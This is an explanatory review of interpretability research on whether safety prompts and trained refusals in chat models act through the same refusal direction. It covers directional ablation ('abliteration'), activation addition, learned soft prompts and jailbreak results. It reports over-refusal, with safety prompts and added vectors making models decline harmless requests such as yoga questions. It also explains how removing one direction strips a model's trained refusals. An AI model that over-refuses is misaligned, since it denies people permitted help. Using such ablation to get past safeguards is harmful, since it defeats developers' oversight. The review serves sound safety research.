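# Do safety prompts and trained refusals act through the same direction inside a language model?

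## What a refusal direction is and what sharing one would mean

A chat model is a language model that developers first train on a large body of text, then train to hold conversations and follow instructions. Chat models refuse some requests, such as writing a scam email. Two safeguards contribute to these refusals. One is training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests. The other is a safety prompt, text placed before the user's request that states what the model must not do. Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, describe safety prompts as a common and lightweight safeguard, because adding one does not change the model's parameters.

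Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests, and the company that runs it has added a prompt instructing it to do the same. Someone then disables the trained refusal by altering the model's internals. The prompt still produces refusals if it works through a separate mechanism, but if both safeguards depend on the same one, the alteration disables both.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction in a model's internal activations controls trained refusal. Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported that safety prompts push activations toward refusal. Neither finding establishes that safety prompts act through that same direction. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), on how models answer people who disclose suicidal thoughts, lists an applied version of the question as unresolved: whether guidance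 from clinicians acts through generic refusal mechanisms.

### The residual stream and the system prompt

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the usual architecture for chat models, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that transforms each token's vector by itself. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an output and adds it:

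x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and everything that one layer passes to a later one travels through it. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate how much any single head or MLP contributed along a chosen direction. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different components can use different parts of it without interfering with each other.

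A system prompt enters the model as ordinary tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that a chat is a single token sequence in which special markers show who is speaking. The speakers are usually the system, the user and the assistant, and the system's instructions come first. In the documentation's example, the system message tells the model to talk like a pirate, and the model answers the user's question in pirate dialect. An instruction to refuse harmful requests would enter the model in the same position and form. It could influence the reply only through attention heads, which carry information from the system prompt's tokens to the tokens where the reply begins.

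Trained refusal, by contrast, is in the weights and needs no instruction in the context. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open chat models, describes how Meta trained its models to refuse. Annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, together with safe replies, and Meta fine-tuned the model on these pairs. After a few thousand demonstrations, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators chose the safest of several replies, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices, then trained the chat model further to produce replies that score well.

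Meta then added a step called context distillation, which gives a reason to expect a shared mechanism. The company put a safety prompt in front of a harmful request, collected the safer reply, and fine-tuned the model to give that reply without the prompt. Part of Llama 2's trained refusal therefore imitates the effect of a safety prompt. This suggests a shared mechanism but doesn't establish one, because fine-tuning constrains the model's words and leaves open how the network produces them. Meta also kept the distilled reply only where the reward model scored it above the original.

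The pirate example suggests the opposite. Chat models follow many instructions unrelated to harm, so they must have some general way of acting on instructions in the context. An instruction to refuse could work that way too, without using whatever safety training built.

### Estimating, adding and removing a direction

A direction is a vector of length one in the space of residual-stream activations. The component of an activation x along a direction r̂ is the number r̂ᵀx. A refusal direction is one along which refusal becomes more likely.

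Arditi and colleagues estimate theirs by difference in means. They run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, average the activations for each set at a given layer and token position, and subtract:

r = mean(x | harmful) − mean(x | harmless)

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

Every combination of layer and position yields a candidate direction. The selected direction is the one that best suppresses refusal when removed and best induces it when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

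Adding it is activation addition, x′ = x + r, which the researchers carry out at one layer and at all token positions. It shifts the activation of a harmless request toward the average for harmful ones. Removing it is directional ablation:

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Here r̂ᵀx measures the component of x along r̂, multiplying by r̂ turns that number into a vector, and the subtraction removes that vector from x. Arditi and colleagues do this at every layer and token position, so a later layer cannot restore the component. "Abliteration" is the popular name for a permanent version of this change that targets refusal.

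A "refusal direction" may not represent refusal specifically. Harmful instructions are also the ones the model refuses, so a difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions does not separate harmfulness from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their directions might represent "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple interpretation. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work that found separate representations for harmfulness and refusal, with the refusal direction mostly reflecting surface signals of refusal. Zheng and colleagues also use the phrase, but for a vector that they fitted to how often models refused, in a compressed version of the activation space, so the shared name is no evidence that the two papers' vectors coincide.

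### A worked example in three dimensions

Take a residual stream with three dimensions and let r̂ = (1, 0, 0). A harmful request without a safety prompt produces the activation (3, 1, 0). With the prompt, it produces (5, 1, 2). The prompt's shift is the difference, (2, 0, 2).

Researchers usually measure how closely two vectors align by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for vectors at right angles. The shift has length √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 and a component of 2 along r̂, so the cosine is 2 / 2.83 ≈ 0.71. Two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, so a researcher who found a cosine of 0.71 would correctly conclude that the prompt pushes activations strongly toward refusal.

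Ablation sets the first coordinate to zero, so the activation becomes (0, 1, 0) without the prompt and (0, 1, 2) with it. The prompt still shifts the activation by (0, 0, 2). Whether this shift has any effect depends on how later layers use the third coordinate, and the cosine does not measure that. Suppose later layers compute a refusal score and the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 1.5. The table gives the scores for two possible models, one that uses only the first coordinate and one that adds the first and third.

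| Condition | Activation | Score from first coordinate only | Score from first plus third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, no prompt | (3, 1, 0) | 3 (refuses) | 3 (refuses) |
| Intact, prompt | (5, 1, 2) | 5 (refuses) | 7 (refuses) |
| Ablated, no prompt | (0, 1, 0) | 0 (complies) | 0 (complies) |
| Ablated, prompt | (0, 1, 2) | 0 (complies) | 2 (refuses) |

Both models have the same activations and the same cosine. Ablating r̂ stops the safety prompt from working in one model but not in the other. A prompt can therefore move activations toward refusal along r̂ without its effect depending on r̂.

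### Three meanings of "the same direction"

The claim that safety prompts and trained refusals act through the same direction could mean that their vectors are aligned, that the refusal direction mediates the prompt's effect, or that the same components produce both. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

A researcher measures *alignment* by computing the shift that the prompt causes and taking its cosine with the refusal direction. The worked example shows alignment without dependence, but dependence without alignment is also possible. Suppose the prompt's shift at some layer is (0, 0, 2), so its cosine with r̂ is zero, and the next layer adds the third coordinate to the first. If refusal depends on the first coordinate, then ablating r̂ at every layer removes the prompt's effect.

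In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) report a similar effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each in turn on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They propose a stricter standard, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer under study. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, they found a direction that controlled refusal and nearly met this standard when paired with the difference-in-means direction.

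*Mediation* is a causal claim. A cause works through an intermediate variable, so blocking that variable blocks the effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, express the importance of a mediator z as an indirect effect:

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is a measure of the output, z₁ is the value of z in a normal run on the input x, and z₂ is a value the experimenter sets. A mediator can be a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer or a direction.

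For a safety prompt, the most natural intervention is to set the component along r̂ to the value it would have had without the prompt. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses an intervention of this form. In the worked example, this means running the model with the prompt but holding the first coordinate at 3, which gives (3, 1, 2). In the model that uses only the first coordinate, the score drops from 5 to 3, its value without the prompt, so the prompt's whole effect goes through the direction. In the model that adds two coordinates, the score drops from 7 to 5. The prompt had raised it by 4, so half of that increase went through the direction.

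The other half is what *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) calls the natural direct effect, the part of an input's influence that does not pass through the mediator. The halves add up to the total effect here because the example is linear. The distributivity paper points out that this is not guaranteed in nonlinear models, so a claim that a direction carries "60 per cent" of a prompt's effect in a real network needs some care.

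Directional ablation sets the first coordinate to zero instead of 3, a more drastic intervention that can give a different answer. Suppose the third coordinate encodes "there is an order to refuse harmful requests", and later layers use it only when the first coordinate, which encodes "this request is harmful", is above 1. The prompt then still raises the score if the first coordinate is held at 3, but fails if it is set to zero. Someone who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the prompt acts by raising the first coordinate, when it acts through the third and only needs the first to be above 1. The practical result is the same for someone relying on the safety prompt, but the explanation of the mechanism is wrong. This mistake is a real risk because nobody has established whether the refusal direction represents refusal or harm.

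*Common components* is the claim that the same parts of the network produce both safeguards. An attention head "writes to" a direction when its output has a nonzero projection onto it. Arditi and colleagues measured this by projecting each component's output onto the refusal direction, and in one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, they picked out the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. Those heads normally attend to the user's instruction. A safety prompt might strengthen the output of these same heads, or it might work through other heads that attend to the system prompt and add the same vector. In the second case, one direction would mediate both safeguards, but different heads would write to it. In the worked example, one head could supply the 3 along r̂ that is there without the prompt, and another head the extra 2. Ablating r̂ would remove both contributions, whereas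 disabling the first head would leave the prompt's contribution in place.

Some sharing close to the output is almost inevitable, because two refusals that both begin "I cannot" require the final layer to make the same words likely, whatever produced them. The claim that the two safeguards share a direction becomes interesting when they converge in earlier layers.

### What each hypothesis predicts

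The most direct test runs a model in all four combinations of safety prompt (present or absent) and refusal direction (intact or removed). The entries below are attack success rates for a model with substantial safety training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a completion judged harmful.

| Hypothesis | Intact, no prompt | Intact, prompt | Removed, no prompt | Removed, prompt |
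|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: the prompt works only through the refusal direction | Low | Low or lower | High | As high as without the prompt |
| Separate: the prompt works without the refusal direction | Low | Low or lower | High | Lower, by the prompt's full effect |
| Partly shared: some of the prompt's effect passes through the direction | Low | Low or lower | High | Lower, by less than the prompt's full effect |

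Only the last column distinguishes the hypotheses. With the direction intact, a well-trained model already refuses nearly every harmful request, so a prompt can hardly increase refusals. This also makes it hard to tell "separate" from "partly shared", because experimenters can't estimate the prompt's full effect from the intact model. They can estimate it by using models with little safety training, or rules that forbid something a model would otherwise do.

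The test also requires that the refusal direction be removed, not just weakened. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran the same four-cell experiment with ordinary fine-tuning in place of ablation. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems, which weakened its refusals as a side effect, and then tested it on 400 direct harmful requests. Without a safety prompt, attack success rose from 2.75% before fine-tuning to 11.00% after. With the prompt, it rose from 0.00% to 1.08%. The prompt prevented about nine tenths of the successes in the fine-tuned model, which looks like the pattern for separate mechanisms, but fine-tuning had only weakened the model's refusals.

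A fully shared mechanism could produce the same numbers. In the worked example, if fine-tuning lowers the first coordinate from 3 to 1 and the model uses only that coordinate, the score without the prompt is 1 and the model complies. Adding the prompt raises the score to 3, which puts the same weakened mechanism back over its threshold, and the model refuses. Lyu and colleagues also found that the outcome depends on how the model was fine-tuned. When they included the safety prompt during fine-tuning, attacks on the resulting model succeeded 18.08% of the time with the prompt and 6.83% without it. The comparison works well for their purpose, which was to find a safer way to fine-tune, but it does not isolate a direction.

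Ablation does isolate one direction, but it has its own difficulties. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) constructs a small network with three hidden units in which only the third carries the signal. Of the other two, one varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and the other is connected to the output but normally stays constant. Copying activations from one input to another along the sum of these two units changes the output exactly as copying the third would, because the intervention activates a normally dormant pathway. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives corresponding figures for a language model completing a sentence with the right name. Intervening along one direction in an MLP cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while replacing the whole MLP's output gave −8%, which means it did not cut the preference. Wu and colleagues have replied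 that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. Even so, showing that changing a direction changes refusal does not quite prove that the unaltered model uses that direction to refuse.

A safety prompt that still works after r̂ is ablated does not need that one direction, but its mechanism might still overlap with trained refusal elsewhere in the network, so this result needs equal caution. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for an earlier part that researchers have disabled. Ablating r̂ at every layer prevents compensation along r̂ but not along other directions, so refusals in the last column may come from a backup route that the intact model hardly uses. Trained refusal may also occupy several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argue, in which case removing one would leave others that a prompt could use.

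## How safety prompts move hidden states in eight chat models

The claim that safety prompts push activations toward refusal comes from Zheng and colleagues. They considered two explanations for why a chat model that answers a harmful request will often refuse it when a safety prompt is added before it. One is that the model is poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the prompt helps it recognise harm. The other is that the model already recognises harm but fails to act on it, and the prompt makes it more likely to refuse.

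The explanations predict different side effects. A prompt that helped the model recognize harm should not increase refusals of harmless requests, and might even reduce them, whereas one that made the model more willing to refuse should increase them. Either kind of prompt could act through the same mechanism as trained refusal. If that mechanism responds to an internal signal of harm, a prompt that strengthened the signal would act at the start of the process, and one that increased willingness to refuse would act nearer the end.

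### What the models answered and refused

Zheng and colleagues needed harmful and harmless queries that were otherwise similar, because differences in wording or length might also change the activations. They had GPT-3.5 write pairs of "How to" questions sharing a verb, such as constructing a false narrative and constructing a sturdy bridge. They dropped pairs whose harmless question GPT-3.5 refused, checked the rest by hand, and kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, averaging 14.0 and 13.8 tokens respectively.

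They put these questions to eight open chat models with 7 billion parameters each. Two of them, llama-2-chat and codellama-instruct, had received extensive safety training, and most of the others had not. Each model answered every question 20 times without a safety prompt and 20 times with each of three prompts: Meta's official prompt for Llama 2 (the "default"), a shortened version, and a prompt from the French company Mistral. The default prompt contains a rule that answers should not include harmful content, and the short one contains only an instruction to help "while being safe". None of the three contains an instruction to refuse anything.

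Zheng and colleagues used a safety classifier from Meta to judge the replies to harmful questions, and counted every safe reply as a refusal. For harmless questions, they searched the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". The table gives their results for the default prompt, as percentages of questions.

| Model | Harmful answered, no prompt | Harmful answered, default prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, default prompt |
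|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| codellama-instruct | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| vicuna-v1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| orca-2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| mistral-instruct-v0.2 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| openchat-3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| openchat-3.5-1210 | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The prompt reduced harmful answers wherever there was room for a reduction, and it increased false refusals in all eight models. The second explanation predicts this increase.

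These percentages overstate how often the models erred, because a question counts if even one of its 20 replies complied with a harmful question or refused a harmless one. Without a prompt, orca-2 answered 54% of the harmful questions at least once, but only 330 of its 2,000 replies complied, or 16.5%. With the default prompt, only 2 replies complied. Llama-2-chat's false refusals roughly doubled, from 54 replies to 112, while the number of questions affected rose fivefold.

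The prompt's wording also had a large effect on some models. Mistral-instruct-v0.1 answered 20% of the harmful questions under the default prompt and 55% under the short one.

The table leaves a gap in the evidence on whether safety prompts and trained refusals share a mechanism. Llama-2-chat, the model with the strongest trained refusal, never answered a harmful question, so safety prompts could not improve its results. The large drops in harmful answers came from models with little safety training, which have less of a trained refusal mechanism for a prompt to share.

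### Where the prompts moved the hidden states

For each question in each condition, Zheng and colleagues recorded the hidden state (also called the activation) of the last input token at the top layer, which is the vector the model uses to compute the first word of its reply. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most, to the 800 vectors from each model and plotted them on the first two axes.

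On this map, harmful and harmless questions formed largely separate groups even without a safety prompt. Zheng and colleagues drew the boundary with logistic regression, which here finds the weighted sum of coordinates that best predicts the probability that a question is harmful. Adding a safety prompt did not noticeably improve the separation on these two axes or on the next four, so they rejected the first explanation.

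Zheng and colleagues fitted a second logistic regression to the same points to predict how often the model had refused each question. Their refusal direction is perpendicular to the new boundary and points toward more refusal. The three prompts moved the points in similar directions, usually with some component toward refusal, most clearly for harmful questions. The researchers took this to confirm the second explanation.

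Their argument against the first explanation is good for questions like theirs, which were deliberately unambiguous. The model separated them so well without a safety prompt that adding one could improve little. Disguised requests may be different. *The Safety Reminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that models that take both images and text, when attacked, often begin to comply and point out the harm only later in the reply. A hidden state recorded before the reply begins would not show this late recognition, and a prompt might help by making it happen earlier.

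Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested much the same two explanations using only model outputs. They asked LLaVA-1.5, another model that takes images and text, whether it would comply with or refuse each query, and measured the probability it gave to refusing. Safety reminders in the system prompt raised this probability for both harmful and benign queries, without necessarily widening the gap between them. Safety fine-tuning had the same effect, while rewriting the query did widen the gap. Prompts and fine-tuning could have similar effects because they share a mechanism, or because two separate mechanisms each make the model more cautious in general.

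When Long and colleagues had the models write actual replies, safety prompts only slightly reduced the share of benign queries they answered. On one benchmark, a reminder to be responsible lowered that share from 96% to 92% in the larger LLaVA model and raised the rate of successful defence against harmful queries from 30% to 47%.

### How much the map says about alignment

Zheng and colleagues' central finding is that the movements "usually have non-zero components" along the refusal direction. They report no cosines. A non-zero component is a much weaker finding than alignment, because nearly any two vectors have one. The sign is more informative, and it was usually toward refusal.

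Even a high cosine on the two-dimensional map would be weak evidence that two directions align in the full space. Two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013 in 4,000 dimensions, compared with 0.64 in two dimensions. Vectors that are almost at right angles in the full space can therefore look well aligned after projection onto the map's two axes. These axes also account for only 55% of the variance in llama-2-chat and 23% in codellama-instruct.

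A further problem is that the 800 points used to fit the direction included questions with safety prompts, so the direction partly reflects the prompts' own effect. Suppose prompts worked through a mechanism unrelated to trained refusal and moved the points along a separate axis. Models refuse more often with a prompt, so points further along that axis would have higher refusal rates, and the fitted direction would tilt toward it. The prompts would then appear to push toward "refusal" even though the two mechanisms were unrelated. A cleaner test would fit the direction to questions without a prompt and then measure whether prompts move activations along it.

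That test would be hard to interpret in llama-2-chat, because without a safety prompt the model refuses nearly all the harmful questions and few others. A direction fitted to its refusals would therefore be close to a direction for harm. Arditi and colleagues' difference in means has the same ambiguity.

### Training a prompt to move queries along the direction

If safety prompts work by moving hidden states toward refusal, then a prompt should work better if it moves the hidden states of harmful queries further toward refusal and those of harmless queries away from it. Zheng and colleagues built Directed Representation Optimization (DRO) on this idea. DRO trains a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that replaces the vectors for a prompt's words. Training can adjust these vectors continuously, whereas a written prompt is limited to the vectors of a fixed vocabulary. DRO leaves the model's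 own parameters unchanged.

The method first reduces the top-layer hidden state x to its coordinates on four principal components and computes a refusal score:

f(x) = wᵀVᵀ(x − a) + b

Here a is the point on which the data are centred, and the columns of V are the four components. The logistic regression on refusal rates gives b and the vector w, which is the refusal direction in the reduced space. The third and fourth coordinates of w were usually close to zero, so it lay nearly in the plane of the two-dimensional map.

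Training starts from a written safety prompt. Let x₀ be a query's hidden state with the original prompt and x_θ its hidden state with the soft prompt, and let Δ = f(x_θ) − f(x₀), the change in the refusal score. The main loss, which training tries to make small, is:

harmful query: −log σ(Δ)

harmless query: −log(1 − σ(Δ))

where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). At the start Δ is 0 and both losses are 0.69. Raising a harmful query's score by 2 cuts its loss to 0.13, and lowering a harmless query's score by 2 does the same. The training signal comes entirely from the hidden state before the reply, and no example replies are involved.

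The loss has two other terms. One has the same form but uses the regression that predicts harm, to preserve the separation between harmful and harmless queries. The other penalises changes to the hidden state outside the four components, because training could otherwise destroy information that the model needs to write good answers.

Zheng and colleagues optimised the prompts on their 200 questions and tested them on other sets. On 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench benchmark, the eight models complied with an average of 49.4% without a prompt, 10.3% with the default Llama 2 prompt and 1.4% after DRO had optimised that prompt. Optimisation also reduced refusals of new harmless questions, from 7.1% to 2.0% on average and from 19% to 5% in llama-2-chat. The quality of answers to ordinary instructions hardly changed. When attackers added adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text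 optimised to make a model comply, DRO reduced average compliance from 13.3% to 3.1%.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced each vector in the trained prompts with the nearest word in the model's vocabulary, 18 of the 24 prompts matched the originals. In one that didn't, for mistral-instruct-v0.2, the instruction that answers "should not include" harmful content became "should have include". That model still complied with only 1% of AdvBench requests under the trained prompt, compared with 3% under the original, so the nearest words don't explain why the trained prompt was effective.

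### How far DRO is a causal test

DRO intervenes on hidden states as well as mapping them. Zheng and colleagues chose a direction, trained prompts to move queries along it, and got the change in behaviour they had predicted. When they left out the refusal term and kept the other two, the soft prompt learned to keep harmful and harmless queries apart, with no direct pressure toward refusal, and average compliance on AdvBench stayed at 10.0%. When they left out the harm term instead, it fell to 0.5%. Moving queries along the refusal direction therefore had an effect on compliance that training on harm alone did not.

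The results varied by model. On MaliciousInstruct, a second set of harmful requests, training without the refusal term cut orca-2's compliance from 22% to 7% but raised mistral-instruct-v0.1's from 31% to 37%. Better recognition of harm may still help some models.

Another of their checks addresses the concern that the direction only describes the prompts used to fit it. They fitted the components and the direction with the default prompt alone, then used them to optimise the short prompt. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct fell from 18.3% to 4.1%, compared with 2.3% when they used all three prompts for the fit. A direction found with one prompt therefore works fairly well for another, although the fit still included prompted questions.

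DRO, however, manipulates the prompt. A soft prompt affects every layer, and the tokens of the reply can attend to it too. DRO trains the prompt to move a single vector at the top layer, but because the prompt has these other effects, the method cannot isolate that vector as the cause of refusal. The penalty on other changes helps only a little, since it applies to the same vector and leaves earlier layers unconstrained.

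Using the top layer weakens the test further. Training a prompt to move the top-layer state toward refusal is close to training it to make "I cannot" a likely opening, and the opening strongly influences whether the model refuses. Tang and colleagues observed that when a reply began with "I" or "As", their models often went on to refuse whether or not the query was harmful. Because the top layer is so close to the output, the direction there may only summarise a decision made in earlier layers.

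DRO also does not test whether a prompt depends on the direction, because Zheng and colleagues ran no ablations. In the three-dimensional example, a soft prompt trained to raise the first coordinate would increase refusals in both models.

It is also unclear how much of DRO's success depends on having targeted refusal in particular. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, trained prompts with an objective that makes no reference to refusal. They compared the activation entering an MLP with the safety instruction, A_safe, and without it, A_clean, and computed:

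λ = ⟨A_safe, A_clean⟩ / ‖A_clean‖²

λ is the component of the new activation along the old one, divided by the old one's length. In the worked example, A_clean is (3, 1, 0) and A_safe is (5, 1, 2), so λ = 16 / 10 = 1.6. Training raises λ on harmful queries and moves it toward 1 on harmless ones, which is meant to strengthen the instruction's effect where it is needed and weaken it elsewhere. λ does not measure refusal, because an instruction that only shifted the activation by (0, 0, 2) would leave λ at 1, even though such a shift can produce a refusal in the example model.

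The objective still worked on a small scale. In Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the original one-sentence instruction gave an attack success rate of 13.81% and a false refusal rate of 19.59%. The best soft prompt lowered them by 3.86 and 4.04 percentage points. A learned prompt can therefore improve both rates without fitting a refusal direction, so DRO's improvement in both is not by itself evidence for that direction. Dherin and colleagues report that DRO seems to achieve larger reductions than their method but generalise less well, so the refusal direction could still be a better target.

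Their baseline also shows the same pattern as the eight older models. Removing the instruction altogether raised attack success to 26.53% and lowered false refusals to 11.59%, so part of the written instruction's safety benefit came from making the model more cautious in general.

### System prompts that adapt to the query

DRO learns one prompt and uses it for every query. In *Sysformer*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small transformer to adapt the system prompt's vectors to each user query, while keeping the chat model frozen. Most of the training signal comes from text, as the combined system learns to give a fixed refusal to harmful queries and to answer safe ones. An additional loss term trains the top-layer hidden state to separate the two kinds of query, an idea they credit to Zheng and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues.

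Sysformer was tested on five models with queries from JailbreakBench. The safe queries in this benchmark often resemble harmful ones. For example, one asks for an article discussing the views of Holocaust deniers. With the short Llama 2 safety prompt, Llama-2-7b-chat refused 100% of the harmful queries and 70% of the safe ones. With Sysformer, it refused 90% and 7%. In Zephyr-7b-beta, which has little safety training, Sysformer raised refusals from 33% to 93% of the harmful queries and from 7% to 17% of the safe ones. The test set had about 30 queries of each kind, so one query changes these figures by more than three points.

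These results show that a system prompt need not make a model more cautious about all queries. A prompt that varies with the query can raise refusals in a lax model and remove most false refusals from a strict one. The results also qualify the case against the first explanation. Sharma and colleagues got their best results in every model with the separation term included, whereas Zheng and colleagues could drop their harm term with little loss in performance. Written prompts may do little to separate harmful queries from harmless ones, but training a prompt to separate them can evidently help.

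The experiment doesn't show whether safety prompts and trained refusals act through the same direction. Sharma and colleagues describe Sysformer as learning the expected refusal direction, but they measured refusal rates, not directions. Their comparison with a fixed learned prompt also doesn't show how Sysformer compares with DRO. They cite Zheng and colleagues as the basis for that prompt, but they trained it with Sysformer's losses, which don't include a refusal direction.

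The gains did not carry over to attacks unlike those in training. Sharma and colleagues tested 16 kinds of jailbreak, which disguise or frame a request to get past a model's refusals. With Sysformer, the models refused about as often as they did with the simpler prompts. Adding examples of six of these attacks to the training data raised refusals considerably, even for attacks not in that data. After this change, the average refusal rate on a wider set of 28 attacks ranged from 48% in zephyr-7b-beta to 73% in Mistral-7B-v0.2.

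## Removing one direction from thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues changed a model's activations directly, whereas the prompt experiments changed them only through the text or vectors the model received. They tested thirteen open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from five families: Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3. In the main experiments, they put each request in the model's standard chat template with no system prompt, so any refusal came from training rather than a safety prompt.

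### Choosing one vector per model

For each model, Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions from existing benchmarks and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests such as describing two benefits of going to college. They subtracted the mean activation for the harmless instructions from the mean for the harmful ones at every layer and at each template token after the instruction, which gave hundreds of candidate vectors in the largest models.

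To compare the candidates, they used 32 more instructions of each kind and a quick measure of refusal. If P is the probability that the reply opens with a word typical of the model's refusals, such as the "I" of "I cannot", the measure is the log-odds:

refusal metric = log(P / (1 − P))

A refusal probability of 99% gives a log-odds score of 4.6, and a probability of 1% gives −4.6. The chosen direction was the candidate whose ablation lowered this score most on harmful instructions, among those that raised it above zero when added on harmless instructions.

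Arditi and colleagues excluded the top fifth of the layers, where removing a direction might only block the opening words of a refusal. The vectors they selected came from layers between about a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the models. They also asked Llama 3 8B, with its direction removed, to repeat the sentence it had used to refuse a request. It did, which shows that removing the direction had not simply blocked the words.

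### Ablation on harmful requests, addition on harmless ones

Arditi and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. The refusal score is the share of replies that contain a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and the safety score is the share that a classifier from Meta judged safe. The intact models refused nearly all the requests, and removing the direction lowered both scores. In Llama 3 8B, it cut the refusal score from 95% to 1% and the safety score from 97% to 15%.

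At least 14% of those replies were therefore safe without being refusals. For example, when asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the ablated Llama 3 70B replied that no such evidence exists. Some replies had the opposite mismatch, opening with a refusal and then helping anyway. Neither score measures refusal exactly, but a fall this large in both is hard to explain as a scoring error.

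For the addition test, Arditi and colleagues added each model's vector while it answered 100 harmless Alpaca instructions. Models that normally answer such requests began to refuse them. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful", and to list present continuous verbs because that would be "illegal and unethical". The effect was weaker in some models than in others. On the harmless instructions used for selection, adding the vector brought the average refusal metric to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, but in Llama 3 70B it reached only 0.1, or roughly even odds of opening with a refusal.

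Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, meaning that refusals nearly disappear without it and that adding it makes the models refuse requests they otherwise would not. The two results support each other. Ablation alone might reduce refusals by damaging something a model needs in order to refuse, and addition alone might cause them through a pathway that is normally dormant. It would be surprising if both were true of the same vector, especially since the test instructions were not used to choose it.

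The vector is necessary for refusal only in the case of direct requests without a system prompt. In the same paper, the altered Llama 2 models gave far fewer harmful answers when they had a system prompt. The vector is sufficient for refusal when the rest of the network is working normally, but other researchers have found several other vectors that are also sufficient.

### Refusal, harm or danger

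Arditi and colleagues leave open whether the vector represents refusal, harm or danger. Their data make it difficult to tell, because they filtered out harmful instructions that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse, which are the cases that would separate refusal from harm. Adding the vector led Gemma to describe yoga as dangerous, but it could have done so even if the vector represents only refusal. A model that has begun a refusal will usually continue with a reason, and most refusals in its training data probably cite harm.

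Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used those cases. In three chat models, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token before the reply. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were mostly similar to those for other harmful requests, and activations for harmless requests that it refused were mostly similar to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the template, requests instead grouped by whether the model refused them. Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in means at each position and called the results a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama 2 7B, the average cosine between them was about 0.1.

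Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to harmless requests could make a model refuse, so the refusals alone could not show that the two directions represented different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also a refusal word. Adding the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly", as expected if the model now classified the request as harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

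This is good evidence that the two directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm. If the refusal direction raised the model's estimate of harm and also made negative words likely, the second effect could hide the first.

Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues mostly found refusal represented. But in three of the thirteen models, the selected vector came from the token right after the instruction, next to the position where harmfulness was clearest. The vectors may therefore represent somewhat different things in different models, even though the same procedure selected them.

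Evidence from base models, which have not had chat training and do not refuse, is also mixed. In four of them, Arditi and colleagues found that activations had a high cosine similarity with the corresponding chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts. Because the direction is already active in models that do not refuse, it probably did not begin as a representation of refusal. Arditi and colleagues suggest that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

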